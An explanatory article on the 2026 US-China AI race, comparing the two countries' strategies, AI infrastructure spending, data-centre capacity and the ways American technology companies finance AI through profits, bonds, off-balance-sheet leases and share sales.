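# The 2026 US-China AI race and why the two countries invest so differently

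## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians, executives and journalists commonly describe their rivalry as a race. Its current phase centres on large language models, computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then converse, write software and carry out tasks for a user. Building and running them takes a lot of expensive hardware. In 2026, American technology companies are spending several times as much on AI as Chinese companies are. The two countries also differ in who supplies the money, what it buys and how investors expect to earn it back.

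Companies and governments in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI model, to spread AI through their economies and to stop depending on foreign suppliers. A country can lead in one of these contests while trailing in another.

### What the money buys

Engineers call AI technology a "stack" because each layer runs on the one beneath it. Chips are the bottom layer. Running a large model requires doing an immense number of simple multiplications at once, and the processors that do this best descend from the graphics chips in video-game computers. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, better known abroad for phones and telecoms equipment. Nvidia relies chiefly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. In 2025, SMIC was the only Chinese company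 able to make advanced "7-nanometre" chips, and every Chinese designer was competing for its limited output, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

The chips go into data centres, warehouse-like buildings full of servers, cabling and cooling equipment. Companies that run very large data centres, and usually rent out capacity as "cloud computing", are called hyperscalers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* by Richard Gray and Michael Gary, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than twice the American total.

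The next layer above the data centres is the models, and the most capable ones at any given time are called "frontier models". The top layer is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and software that inspects factory parts or drafts a doctor's notes.

| Layer | Main American companies | Main Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren; SMIC as manufacturer |
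| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax |
| Applications | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and many smaller firms | Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and many smaller firms |

Some companies work at every level. Alibaba, which began in online retail, designs AI chips, rents out cloud capacity and trains the Qwen family of models. The American companies are much bigger by stock-market value, though. On 2 January 2026, by Gray and Gary's count, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone and little more than a quarter as much as Nvidia.

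An AI model costs money both to train and to run. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next prediction slightly better. A big training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before any customer uses the model. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Each answer costs little, but every question adds to the total, so a popular model can cost more to run than to train.

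Developers usually charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. When the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model, it charged $0.55 for a million input tokens and $2.19 for a million output tokens. At those prices, a business that sent the model a million queries of 1,000 tokens each and got 1,000-token replies would pay $2,740. Training and inference also place different demands on hardware. MERICS researchers found Huawei's chips especially unsuitable for large training runs, partly because it is hard to make thousands of them work together without crashes. People in the industry call the processing power available for either purpose "compute."

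### The vocabulary of AI money

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly chips, servers, data centres and their power supply. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations produce, minus its capex. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion in a year and it spends $80 billion on data centres, it has $20 billion of free cash flow, which it can pay out to shareholders or save. If it raises capex to $120 billion, free cash flow falls to minus $20 billion, and it must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

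Young AI companies prefer to quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and usage income projected over a full year. A start-up that takes in $1 billion in December can report an ARR of $12 billion even if it earned only $5 billion that calendar year. ARR is a fair indication of where a fast-growing company's sales are heading, but it includes money the company has not yet earned.

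China invests in sectors the state favours through government guidance funds, which have no close American equivalent. A ministry, province or city puts up public money, usually invites other investors to add theirs, and has the fund buy stakes in companies in those sectors. Unlike a subsidy, this makes the government a shareholder with a claim on any profits. The best known of these funds, the "Big Fund" for semiconductors, dates from 2014.

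Companies also differ in whether they sell their models or give them away. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The training code and data normally stay private, according to MERICS researchers, so outsiders can build on such a model but cannot recreate it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay for access. Open weights help a model spread quickly but make it harder to charge for, because a rival cloud company can run it for its own customers.

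### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

On 20 July 2017, well before chatbots became popular, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. One of its principles, "Market-Dominant", was that companies would choose the technical routes and the government would plan, support and regulate. People who later describe China's AI effort as purely state-run tend to leave out this principle.

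The United States responded on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, limited China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave mainly military reasons, but one of the officials who presented the rules also cited China's wish to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

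Less than eight weeks later, on 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it became the fastest-growing technology product in history up to then. The US government had therefore begun to treat AI chips as a strategic good before most people had used a program like ChatGPT.

Two announcements in January 2025 shaped the popular image of the United States and China as following opposite strategies. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model that anyone could use commercially, and reported that it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning. The next day, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately.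 Its initial shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX; the US government was not a shareholder. Over the following days, investors considered what a cheap and capable Chinese model meant for companies that sold expensive hardware. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% on 27 January, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

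Both governments then wrote new strategies. On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", whose first sentence places the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It has three parts: faster innovation, mostly through lighter regulation; more data centres and power plants; and the export of American technology to allies. China's State Council followed on 26 August with *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI+, a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants "smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Because smart devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and home appliances,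 China could hit these targets without many firms having reorganised their work around AI.

On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026–2030. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Five years before the plan was adopted, Chinese science policymakers were still worried about falling too far behind the United States, the researcher Meicen Sun recalled in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

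### Three contests under one name

Most Americans in the field use "the race" to mean the contest to build the most capable AI model. Many of them believe it leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, and perhaps to superintelligence, AI well beyond that. In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted something equivalent to AGI within 12 to 24 months. Some people compare building AGI to building the atomic bomb and expect whoever gets there first to win the wider geopolitical competition. That depends on how fast the leader's AI improves. If it could rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent. If rivals can catch up within months, the leader gains only a period of higher sales and some military advantage.

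Chinese officials have made a smaller bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 15th Five-Year Plan has a single clause on it, about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*). Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina collection, notes that the government's 2026 work report left AGI out. But she points out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to build it, so not every Chinese laboratory shares the officials' caution.

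The two countries also compete to spread AI through their economies, which economists call diffusion. A country can do well at this with models that are merely good enough. Gray and Gary describe the Chinese theory as a bet that models fitted to particular commercial needs will deliver economic benefits sooner than frontier models. American officials care about diffusion too. The administration's Action Plan, reproduced with commentary in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025), names "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck. Which country leads depends on the measure. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% of working-age Chinese. Gray and Gary convert those shares to about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese, which gives China about 2.6 times as many users.

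The third aim, independence from foreign suppliers, matters far more to China. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Politburo, the top body of the Communist Party, that the country needed an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. American officials want other countries to rely on the United States, and the Action Plan aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a tension there, since foreign governments that hear Washington call for dominance have reason to worry about relying on it. The United States isn't self-sufficient either. It needs chips from Taiwan, and some of its companies have come to like Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service.

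Spending that helps a country in one contest can hurt it in another. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China, while Huawei sold only about 200,000 AI chips despite lower prices, because Chinese developers who wanted good models preferred Nvidia's. The Chinese state pushes developers towards domestic chips. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, writes in the DigiChina collection that large public-sector contracts in practice now require compatibility with Chinese chips, and that Zhipu adapted its models accordingly. A Chinese company that buys Huawei hardware gains some independence but, at least for training, loses some capability. The trade-off is milder in the United States, where a data centre built to train a frontier model can later serve ordinary users, although hospitals and small firms may not want what it offers.

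Chorzempa warns against treating the two countries as opposites. Both governments want to accelerate AI, both favour open models despite the safety risks, and both describe AI as decisive for national power. He finds that they differ most in the role of the state. American officials mostly try to remove obstacles for private companies, while Chinese officials try to organise a supply of chips, computing power and data that does not depend on the United States.

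Whether "state-led versus market-led" is a fair description depends on where the money comes from. How much does each country spend, on which layers, and who supplies the money? What do the two governments themselves pay for, and what returns do investors expect? The causes are also disputed, since export controls, the depth of American capital markets and sincere disagreement about AGI could each explain why the strategies diverged. The consequences include who leads in each contest and who would bear the losses if a bet went wrong. The most serious consequence concerns safety, because rivals can fall into a race dynamic in which each takes more risk than it would like for fear of being overtaken. Does the gap in spending make that more likely, and if so, could Washington and Beijing agree to slow down?

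## How much does each country spend on AI?

American companies are spending roughly six times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese companies in 2026. Published comparisons range from about 2 to 1 up to 23 to 1 because they measure different things.

The ratio of 23 comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, which compares private investment in AI companies. Ratios of 6 or 7 come from comparing capital expenditure (capex). *Follow the CAPEX*, by the technology investor Fitzgerald (2026), adds up what four American companies have told shareholders they will spend. For China, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) uses a survey of 13 companies. Goldman Sachs compared only the biggest technology companies on each side, in a note quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*.

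The ratio of about 2 comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis that measured data centres in gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The bank Jefferies compared each country's capital spending with its companies' sales, and its results appear in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

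| Measure, scope and date | United States | China | Ratio | Source | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 | Stanford HAI | How easily can a start-up raise money? |
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 forecast; 13 Chinese companies surveyed | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 to 1 | Rhodium Group | How much is each country's industry investing now? |
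| Capex, 2026 forecast; five US and four Chinese companies | over $750 billion | about $100 billion | 7.5 to 1 | Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn | How do the largest technology companies compare? |
| Capex guidance for 2026; four US companies | $720–740 billion | – | – | Fitzgerald | What have American companies promised? |
| Data centres of all kinds, 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues | How much room and power is there for chips? |
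| Data centres of all kinds, mid-2025 | – | 60% of the US level | 1.7 to 1 | Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn | The same, a year earlier |
| Capex as a share of sales, second quarter of 2026; cloud companies | 33% | 25% | 1.3 to 1 | Jefferies, in 金融界 | How hard are companies stretching? |

### Money from private investors

Stanford HAI took its figures from Quid, a database of investment deals. They cover venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few very large deals make up a good part of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round were each bigger than the total Stanford HAI recorded for China in 2025. The gap in the number of newly funded companies is narrower, with 1,953 in the United States and 161 in China, or about 12 to 1. The gap in generative AI funding is much wider,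 with $163.6 billion in the United States and $1.5 billion in China.

This measure of private investment leaves out what companies spend from their own profits, such as the $51 billion Google spent on servers and buildings in the third quarter of 2026. It probably misses a larger share of China's AI spending than of America's. A December 2025 UBS Securities analysis, reported in Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*, found that parent companies fund the leading Chinese model developers from internal cash flow. Alibaba can train its Qwen models without a funding round, whereas OpenAI has to raise money from investors.

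Quid also leaves out government-backed funding. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025. American companies received $757.3 billion of private money from 2013 to 2025, which is 5.7 times the Chinese private total and 2.4 times the Chinese total with guidance funds included. The second ratio understates the American lead because the guidance-fund estimate starts 13 years earlier than the private one. Adding American public contracts and grants for AI, which Stanford HAI puts at about $20.4 billion for 2013–2024, hardly changes the ratio.

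The $12.4 billion figure for Chinese venture funding looks about right. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026), which uses a separate database, gives $10.5 billion for 2025. Both figures are well below the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion, and both are already out of date. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Lee, in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter.

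Official Chinese figures are larger still. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), the capital's AI companies raised that sum in the first half of 2026, over 30% of the national total. That implies roughly 300 billion yuan, or $45 billion, for the whole country in six months. Either financing surged in the second quarter or the city defines financing more broadly than the venture databases do.

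Adding the private investment figures to the capex figures would count a lot of money twice. OpenAI, for example, has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing capacity with Oracle, which has to build and equip data centres to supply it. When OpenAI pays Oracle with its investors' money and Oracle spends that money on data centres, it appears in both sets of figures.

### What companies spend on chips and buildings

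Capex is the best guide to what each country's industry is spending now. At the end of October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Their combined forecast has risen by at least $80 billion since January, when it was about $640 billion. That increase is nearly as much as Goldman Sachs expects China's four largest technology companies to spend in all of 2026.

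Even so, $720–740 billion is an imperfect measure of American AI spending. It includes Amazon's spending on its retail business, which makes it too high. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. The figure also leaves out every company except the four. SpaceX's AI division spent $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who tracks company filings. That is more than Tencent, the Chinese internet group behind WeChat, has spent in any quarter this year. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimates that six American companies will together spend over $785 billion (Caixin Global, *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers*, 2026). Those six have also committed to about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases, most of which have not started.

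Chinese totals vary more, mainly because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is privately held and doesn't publish accounts as Alibaba and Tencent do. In May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described internal discussions of a budget more than double the previous year's. But The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, citing the South China Morning Post, put the 2026 plan at just over 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion.

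*腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) reports from Tencent's accounts that the company spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Alibaba spent 145 billion yuan. If both spend as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, their combined total for the year will be about $66 billion. Baidu would add around $6 billion at its second-quarter pace. By this rough calculation, the four Chinese companies would spend about $100 billion if ByteDance spends $30 billion, which matches Goldman's estimate, and about $140 billion if ByteDance spends $70 billion, which matches Moody's. The four American companies would spend about 7 times as much as the lower total, or 5 times as much as the higher one.

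Rhodium Group's forecast of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) is close to Moody's figure but covers different companies. Rhodium surveyed 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three state-owned telecoms operators, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and four companies that build and rent out data centres. ByteDance isn't among them, but the forecast apparently includes it, because Rhodium names its larger budget as the biggest contributor to this year's growth. Rhodium compares the total with about $800 billion of American data-centre investment and puts China's build-out at 15–20% of America's.

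Some Chinese spending is also missing from capex because companies pay for chips and computing capacity in advance. Tencent reported capex of 81.4 billion yuan for the third quarter, over six times as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). The prepayments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capex. Some of that money will presumably enter capex later, when the equipment arrives.

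The ratio of American to Chinese spending has been falling slowly. Capital Group, an American asset manager whose estimates Lee quotes, expects spending by the big American companies to rise from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, and spending by their Chinese counterparts to rise from $57 billion to $118 billion. That would lower the ratio from 7.5 to 6.7 but widen the gap from $368 billion to $673 billion. Other estimates for 2025 go as high as ten to one. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, attributes that ratio for data-centre investment to Rhodium. UBS Securities reached a similar ratio with almost the same Chinese total as Capital Group, about $57 billion, so its American total must be higher.

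### How many data centres each country has

The United States has only about twice China's data centre capacity, measured by power. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and found over 24 GW, against 56 GW for the United States at the end of 2026. They warn that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. The better-known estimates still give similar ratios between the two countries. Moody's uses International Energy Agency (IEA) figures of 52 GW for the United States and 28 GW for China at the end of 2025, and Axios (2026) reported an estimate by the Norwegian consultancy Rystad that the American share of world capacity was double China's. Analysts agree less on the amounts, and the IEA's figure for Chinese capacity in 2025 is higher than SemiAnalysis's for 2026.

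These totals include ordinary data centres that host websites, company databases and video. State telecoms operators built much of China's stock in the 2010s for small customers, and they still own a third of it. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy rates in China and a shortage of the facilities that AI companies want. An empty hall designed for office servers counts towards the national total, even though nobody trains models there. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that AI facilities' electricity use rose 50% worldwide in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres overall.

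The same electricity supports far more computing power on Nvidia's newest processors than on older ones, and American export rules keep some of the best chips out of China. A country with half the gigawatts could therefore have much less than half the computing power. The 2-to-1 ratio is useful mainly for judging how quickly China could put chips to work if it got them.

Data-centre totals are also based on location, while capex totals are based on the company's nationality. ByteDance is investing in a $25 billion project in Thailand, and Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers. Amazon plans to invest over $35 billion in India by 2030. So some of China's AI runs outside China, and some American capex pays for data centres abroad.

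### Why the dollars and the gigawatts disagree

Goldman Sachs thinks capex makes China look weaker than it is, because China builds data centres much more cheaply than the US and the state accounts for much of the country's AI spending.

Construction is cheaper in China, and Moody's points to the cost of land and building work. Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, largely free of the power constraints, labour shortages and public protests that delay American projects. But most of the money goes on equipment. In the third quarter, Google put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. If Chinese builders could put up the same building for half the price, a project with Google's mix of costs would be only about 18% cheaper. Chinese companies get no comparable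 discount on imported chips, which Goldman Sachs says have traditionally taken 50–75% of their capex.

The Chinese state's share is harder to track. Goldman cites a plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks during 2026–2030. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, traces the number to a January 2025 press conference, where officials projected that new data infrastructure would "drive" about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. If so, the figure is a forecast of public and private spending combined, and adding it to company capex would count some of the money twice. Even if all of it, about $60 billion a year, were new public money on top of Rhodium's $139 billion, American spending would still be four times as high.

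Rhodium's total already includes the state telecoms operators, so cheap construction and state money can explain only part of why the American lead is 6 to 1 in dollars but about 2 to 1 in gigawatts. Timing probably explains much of the rest, because capacity builds up over decades and capex covers a single year. American companies are spending about $14 billion this year for every gigawatt of existing data centre capacity in the United States, and Chinese companies about $6 billion for every gigawatt in China. Much of the American money is going into expensive new AI chips, which China's older data centres mostly lack.

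### Spending relative to size

American technology companies are also much larger, so Chinese ones could be spending as large a share of their sales on capex while spending less in total. Jefferies calculated that Chinese cloud companies spent 25% of their sales on capex in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for American ones. UBS Securities had found a much wider gap in the third quarter of 2025, when the shares were 10% and 27%. The two banks may have used different groups of companies, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large change.

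Jefferies also divided capex by cloud revenue alone. On this measure the Chinese companies were ahead of the American ones in the second quarter, at 176% against 130%. *China catching up with US in AI spending, Jefferies says* reported them ahead in the June quarter of 2025 too, at 121% against 94%. Over the previous four quarters, however, they were slightly behind, at 111% against 119%. The four-quarter figure is more reliable because Chinese capex is so uneven that one strong quarter can easily suggest China has overtaken the United States. KrASIA's *Alibaba's cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* shows that Alibaba's capex fell from 38.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 26.9 billion in the March quarter of 2026, then jumped to 67.7 billion in the June quarter, which the company attributed partly to the timing of purchases.

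Comparing capex with cloud revenue is questionable because Alibaba and Tencent use many of their AI chips to improve their own advertising, shopping and games, and the benefit appears in those businesses' sales. A high ratio of capex to cloud revenue may only mean that a company rents out little of what it buys. Comparing capex with total sales is fairer.

If Chinese companies had matched the American rate of 33% of revenue in the second quarter, their capex would have been about a third higher, and a ratio of 6 to 1 for the year would fall to about 4.5 to 1. Most of the present gap therefore comes from the size of the companies. Size explained less of the gap in 2025, when Chinese companies were smaller and also far more cautious. They have quickly become less cautious, but they still have much less revenue to spend.

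## Where do American companies get the money?

Until 2026, the largest American technology companies paid for most of their AI data centres out of their own profits. Their capital spending has since outgrown those profits, so they also sell bonds and rent data centres that other investors have paid for. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sells new shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they raise money from outside investors, some of which are also their suppliers.

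### Profits from advertising and cloud computing

Most of the money still comes from the companies' ordinary business. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's search business took in $63.4 billion, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Meta, which earns nearly all its income from advertising, had sales of $64.6 billion. Cloud computing is also very profitable. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, and Google's made $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion, according to Yicai.

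Even companies this rich can spend more on capex than their operations bring in. Meta's operations produced $32.8 billion in cash in the third quarter, but it spent $34.9 billion on capex. That left free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

Rhodium Group calculates that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $28 billion. In the third quarter, three of the four biggest spenders had negative free cash flow.

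| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |

Alphabet's quarterly figure was lower partly because it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell to customers. But the four companies' combined free cash flow also fell over a longer period, to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Yicai reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects those four, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

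A company with negative free cash flow can still report a large profit, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over about six years in its profit figures. Its bank balance shrinks in the meantime, so it needs a source of cash whether or not future sales will cover the spending.

### Bonds

Bondholders have supplied most of the money. Rhodium Group puts the same five companies' net borrowing (new debt minus repayments) at $90 billion in 2025 and $163 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, mainly through long-term bonds.

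Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). On bonds due in 2046, Microsoft agreed to pay 6.15% a year, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. Lenders charge more when they think a company is more likely to default, and Oracle has to build data centres for its $300 billion contract with OpenAI before OpenAI pays to use them.

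Interest rates have risen generally, so AI isn't the only reason these bonds are expensive. But the companies will pay more interest as they replace old bonds that fall due. In February 2027 Microsoft must repay $4 billion that it borrowed in 2017 at 3.3%. If it borrowed that money again at 6.15%, the annual interest would rise from $132 million to $246 million. Microsoft can easily afford that, but a company with less cash and a lot more debt to replace would find it harder.

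In November 2026, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, took its first close look at this borrowing. It counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, including borrowing by smaller companies and individual projects, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. That is about five times the total for all of 2023. Advanced computing also accounts for about 31% of 2026 bond sales by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% in 2023.

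At the end of October, S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative, which means it may lower the rating, and forecast that Meta would run a $71 billion cash deficit in 2027, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

### Debt that belongs to someone else

Companies can also get a data centre without borrowing the money themselves, usually through a special-purpose company that exists only to own one project and borrow against it. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-known example. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis, explains how it works.

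Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the company that owns the Hyperion data centre, and Meta owns 20%. The company sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction. Meta is building the data centre and will rent it from 2029, and the company will use the rent to repay its bondholders. Because Meta is only a minority owner, neither the building nor the bonds appear on Meta's balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes.

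Meta's first lease lasts only four years, although Meta can extend it to 20, and a half-empty data centre in rural Louisiana might not be worth $27 billion. So Meta promised to compensate the bondholders for losses if it leaves early. The guarantee is worth up to $28 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Meta considers it unlikely that it will have to pay, so accounting rules let it record no liability.

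Meta gains flexibility, which has some value when AI chips last only four to six years. But if it leaves after four years, it may owe a large sum just when demand for data centres is weak. Meta disclosed an initial lease commitment of about $12.3 billion for Hyperion, less than half of what it has guaranteed, so its debts and leases alone understate how much it could owe.

Ordinary leases serve a similar purpose, and Microsoft relies on them for part of its capacity. A developer finds a tenant, borrows against the signed lease, builds the data centre and repays its lenders from the rent. The tenant adds the lease to its balance sheet only when the developer hands over the building. For example, Microsoft's capex for the third quarter of 2026, which includes some leases, was $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion or so, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft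 still wanted that capacity, but had not yet recorded its cost.

By August 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had signed about $1.09 trillion of leases that had not yet started, according to Reuters figures in StartupCafe's *Companiile mari de tehnologie își asumă obligaţii de peste 1.000 miliarde dolari* (2026). Meta accounted for $347 billion at the end of June.

### Who lends to the developers

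Some of the money behind these leases comes from private credit, which means loans that investment funds make directly to companies rather than through the public bond market. The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier part of the developers' debt. People with life insurance may therefore be helping to finance data centres without knowing it.

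The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, private credit funds and electricity suppliers, according to Lichtenberg. That figure covers much more than AI, since electricity suppliers and Microsoft would borrow from banks anyway. Shaping Tomorrow cites estimates of bank lending to private credit funds that run from $220 billion to $500 billion. The range is so wide that regulators can't be sure how much of the risk would come back to the banks.

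Smaller companies pay much more to borrow than Microsoft does. One example is CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. Investors can insure against a company failing to repay its debts by buying a credit default swap. Moltzen reports that on 30 November, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $2.3 million upfront plus $500,000 a year, or $4.8 million in all. The same insurance on Nvidia's debt cost about $656,000.

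Chip designers sometimes help customers borrow money to buy AI chips. The customer can offer the chips as collateral, but lenders worry that the chips will lose value quickly. The designer can therefore guarantee a minimum resale value and pay the difference if the lender has to sell the chips for less. The guarantee helps the designer make the sale but could cost it money later.

### Why Alphabet sold shares

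In June 2026 Alphabet arranged to sell about $84.75 billion of new shares, the largest share offering by any company up to then (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). It had planned to raise $80 billion through public offerings, gradual share sales and a $10 billion purchase by the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet to raise $80bn by share issue to expand AI capabilities*).

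Alphabet sold new shares as well as borrowing in dollars, euros and Canadian dollars. A company must pay interest on bonds and repay them on a fixed date, whatever happens to its sales, but it pays shareholders only if it can afford to. When it sells new shares, each existing share represents a slightly smaller part of the company. Alphabet was worth nearly $4 trillion in late October, before a fall of almost 13% in one day, so the new shares amounted to only about 2% of its value. The sale was a cheap way to raise a very large sum without adding to the company's debts.

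### How OpenAI and Anthropic raise money

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic first raised money by selling shares privately. Most of the $172 billion that they and xAI raised in the first quarter of 2026 went to OpenAI. In February OpenAI announced planned investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. Few private investors can provide sums this large, and the companies are now turning to the stock market. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June, and analysts expect OpenAI to follow in 2027.

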